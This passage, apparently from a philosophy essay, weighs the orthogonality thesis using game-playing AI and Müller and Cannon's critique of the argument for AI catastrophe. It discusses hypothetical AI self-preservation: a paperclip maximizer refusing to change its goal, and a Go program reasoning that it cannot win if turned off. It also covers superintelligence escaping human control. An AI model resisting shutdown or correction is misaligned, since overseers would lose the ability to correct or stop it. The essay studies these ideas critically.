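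*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that an extremely intelligent paperclip maximizer is possible, but predicts that such agents would tend to lose to competitors that value intelligence itself. The writer would reconsider if agents with rigid, narrow targets routinely won in complex environments. Specialists trained for a single payoff tend to beat general game players, but only in small worlds with fixed rules. Designers also chose the goals in the experiments described here, so competition did not determine which goals survived.

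Game-playing programs also have no opportunity to change their goals. Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent would normally protect its final goal. A paperclip maximizer, for example, would refuse to adopt a different goal because it would then make fewer paperclips. But he accepts that the thesis would be in doubt if some goals proved especially hard for an agent to keep. This would be difficult to test in a game. If a designer added a move that reverses the payoffs, a search program would treat it like any other move and play it whenever it led to a better final result. The program would still be maximizing its payoff, so its final goal would not have changed.

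### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine an argument that AI could destroy humanity. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, so the conclusion doesn't follow. An AI that could escape human control would need *general* intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and consider the wider situation. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal.

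Game programs are one of the main examples of instrumental intelligence. AlphaZero is far better than any person at chess, but it knows nothing outside the game. By contrast, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide to lose, because the point is for both of them to enjoy it, or may stop playing to deal with something more important.

The evidence from games therefore supports the thesis mainly in the sense Müller and Cannon already accept. The earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence* repeats a commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The question implies that no amount of chess skill would be enough, and Müller and Cannon can agree because chess skill is not general intelligence.

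Müller and Cannon imagine a much more powerful Go program, AlphaGo+++. People who fear such a system suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off". Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They see no reason why a system that can work out what is relevant to its task would stop before questioning the task itself.

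Dung replies that the program might have this thought without being motivated by it. A superintelligence could write excellent papers on ethics and still care only about paperclips, because changing its goal wouldn't produce more paperclips. WorstFish, which uses knowledge of good chess to play badly, is a very simple example of a program that can apply one standard but pursues another. But its builder programmed it to do this and it can't reconsider, so it doesn't show what a system that could reconsider would do.

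Müller and Cannon also limit their objection to the case for catastrophe, which they argue is invalid as it stands. They accept that instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. To test their objection with a game, researchers would need a player that could understand reasons for not trying to win. A language model comes closer to this than AlphaZero does, because it was trained on text about children as well as chess. None of the language-model tests described earlier examined whether a model would question the goal it was given.
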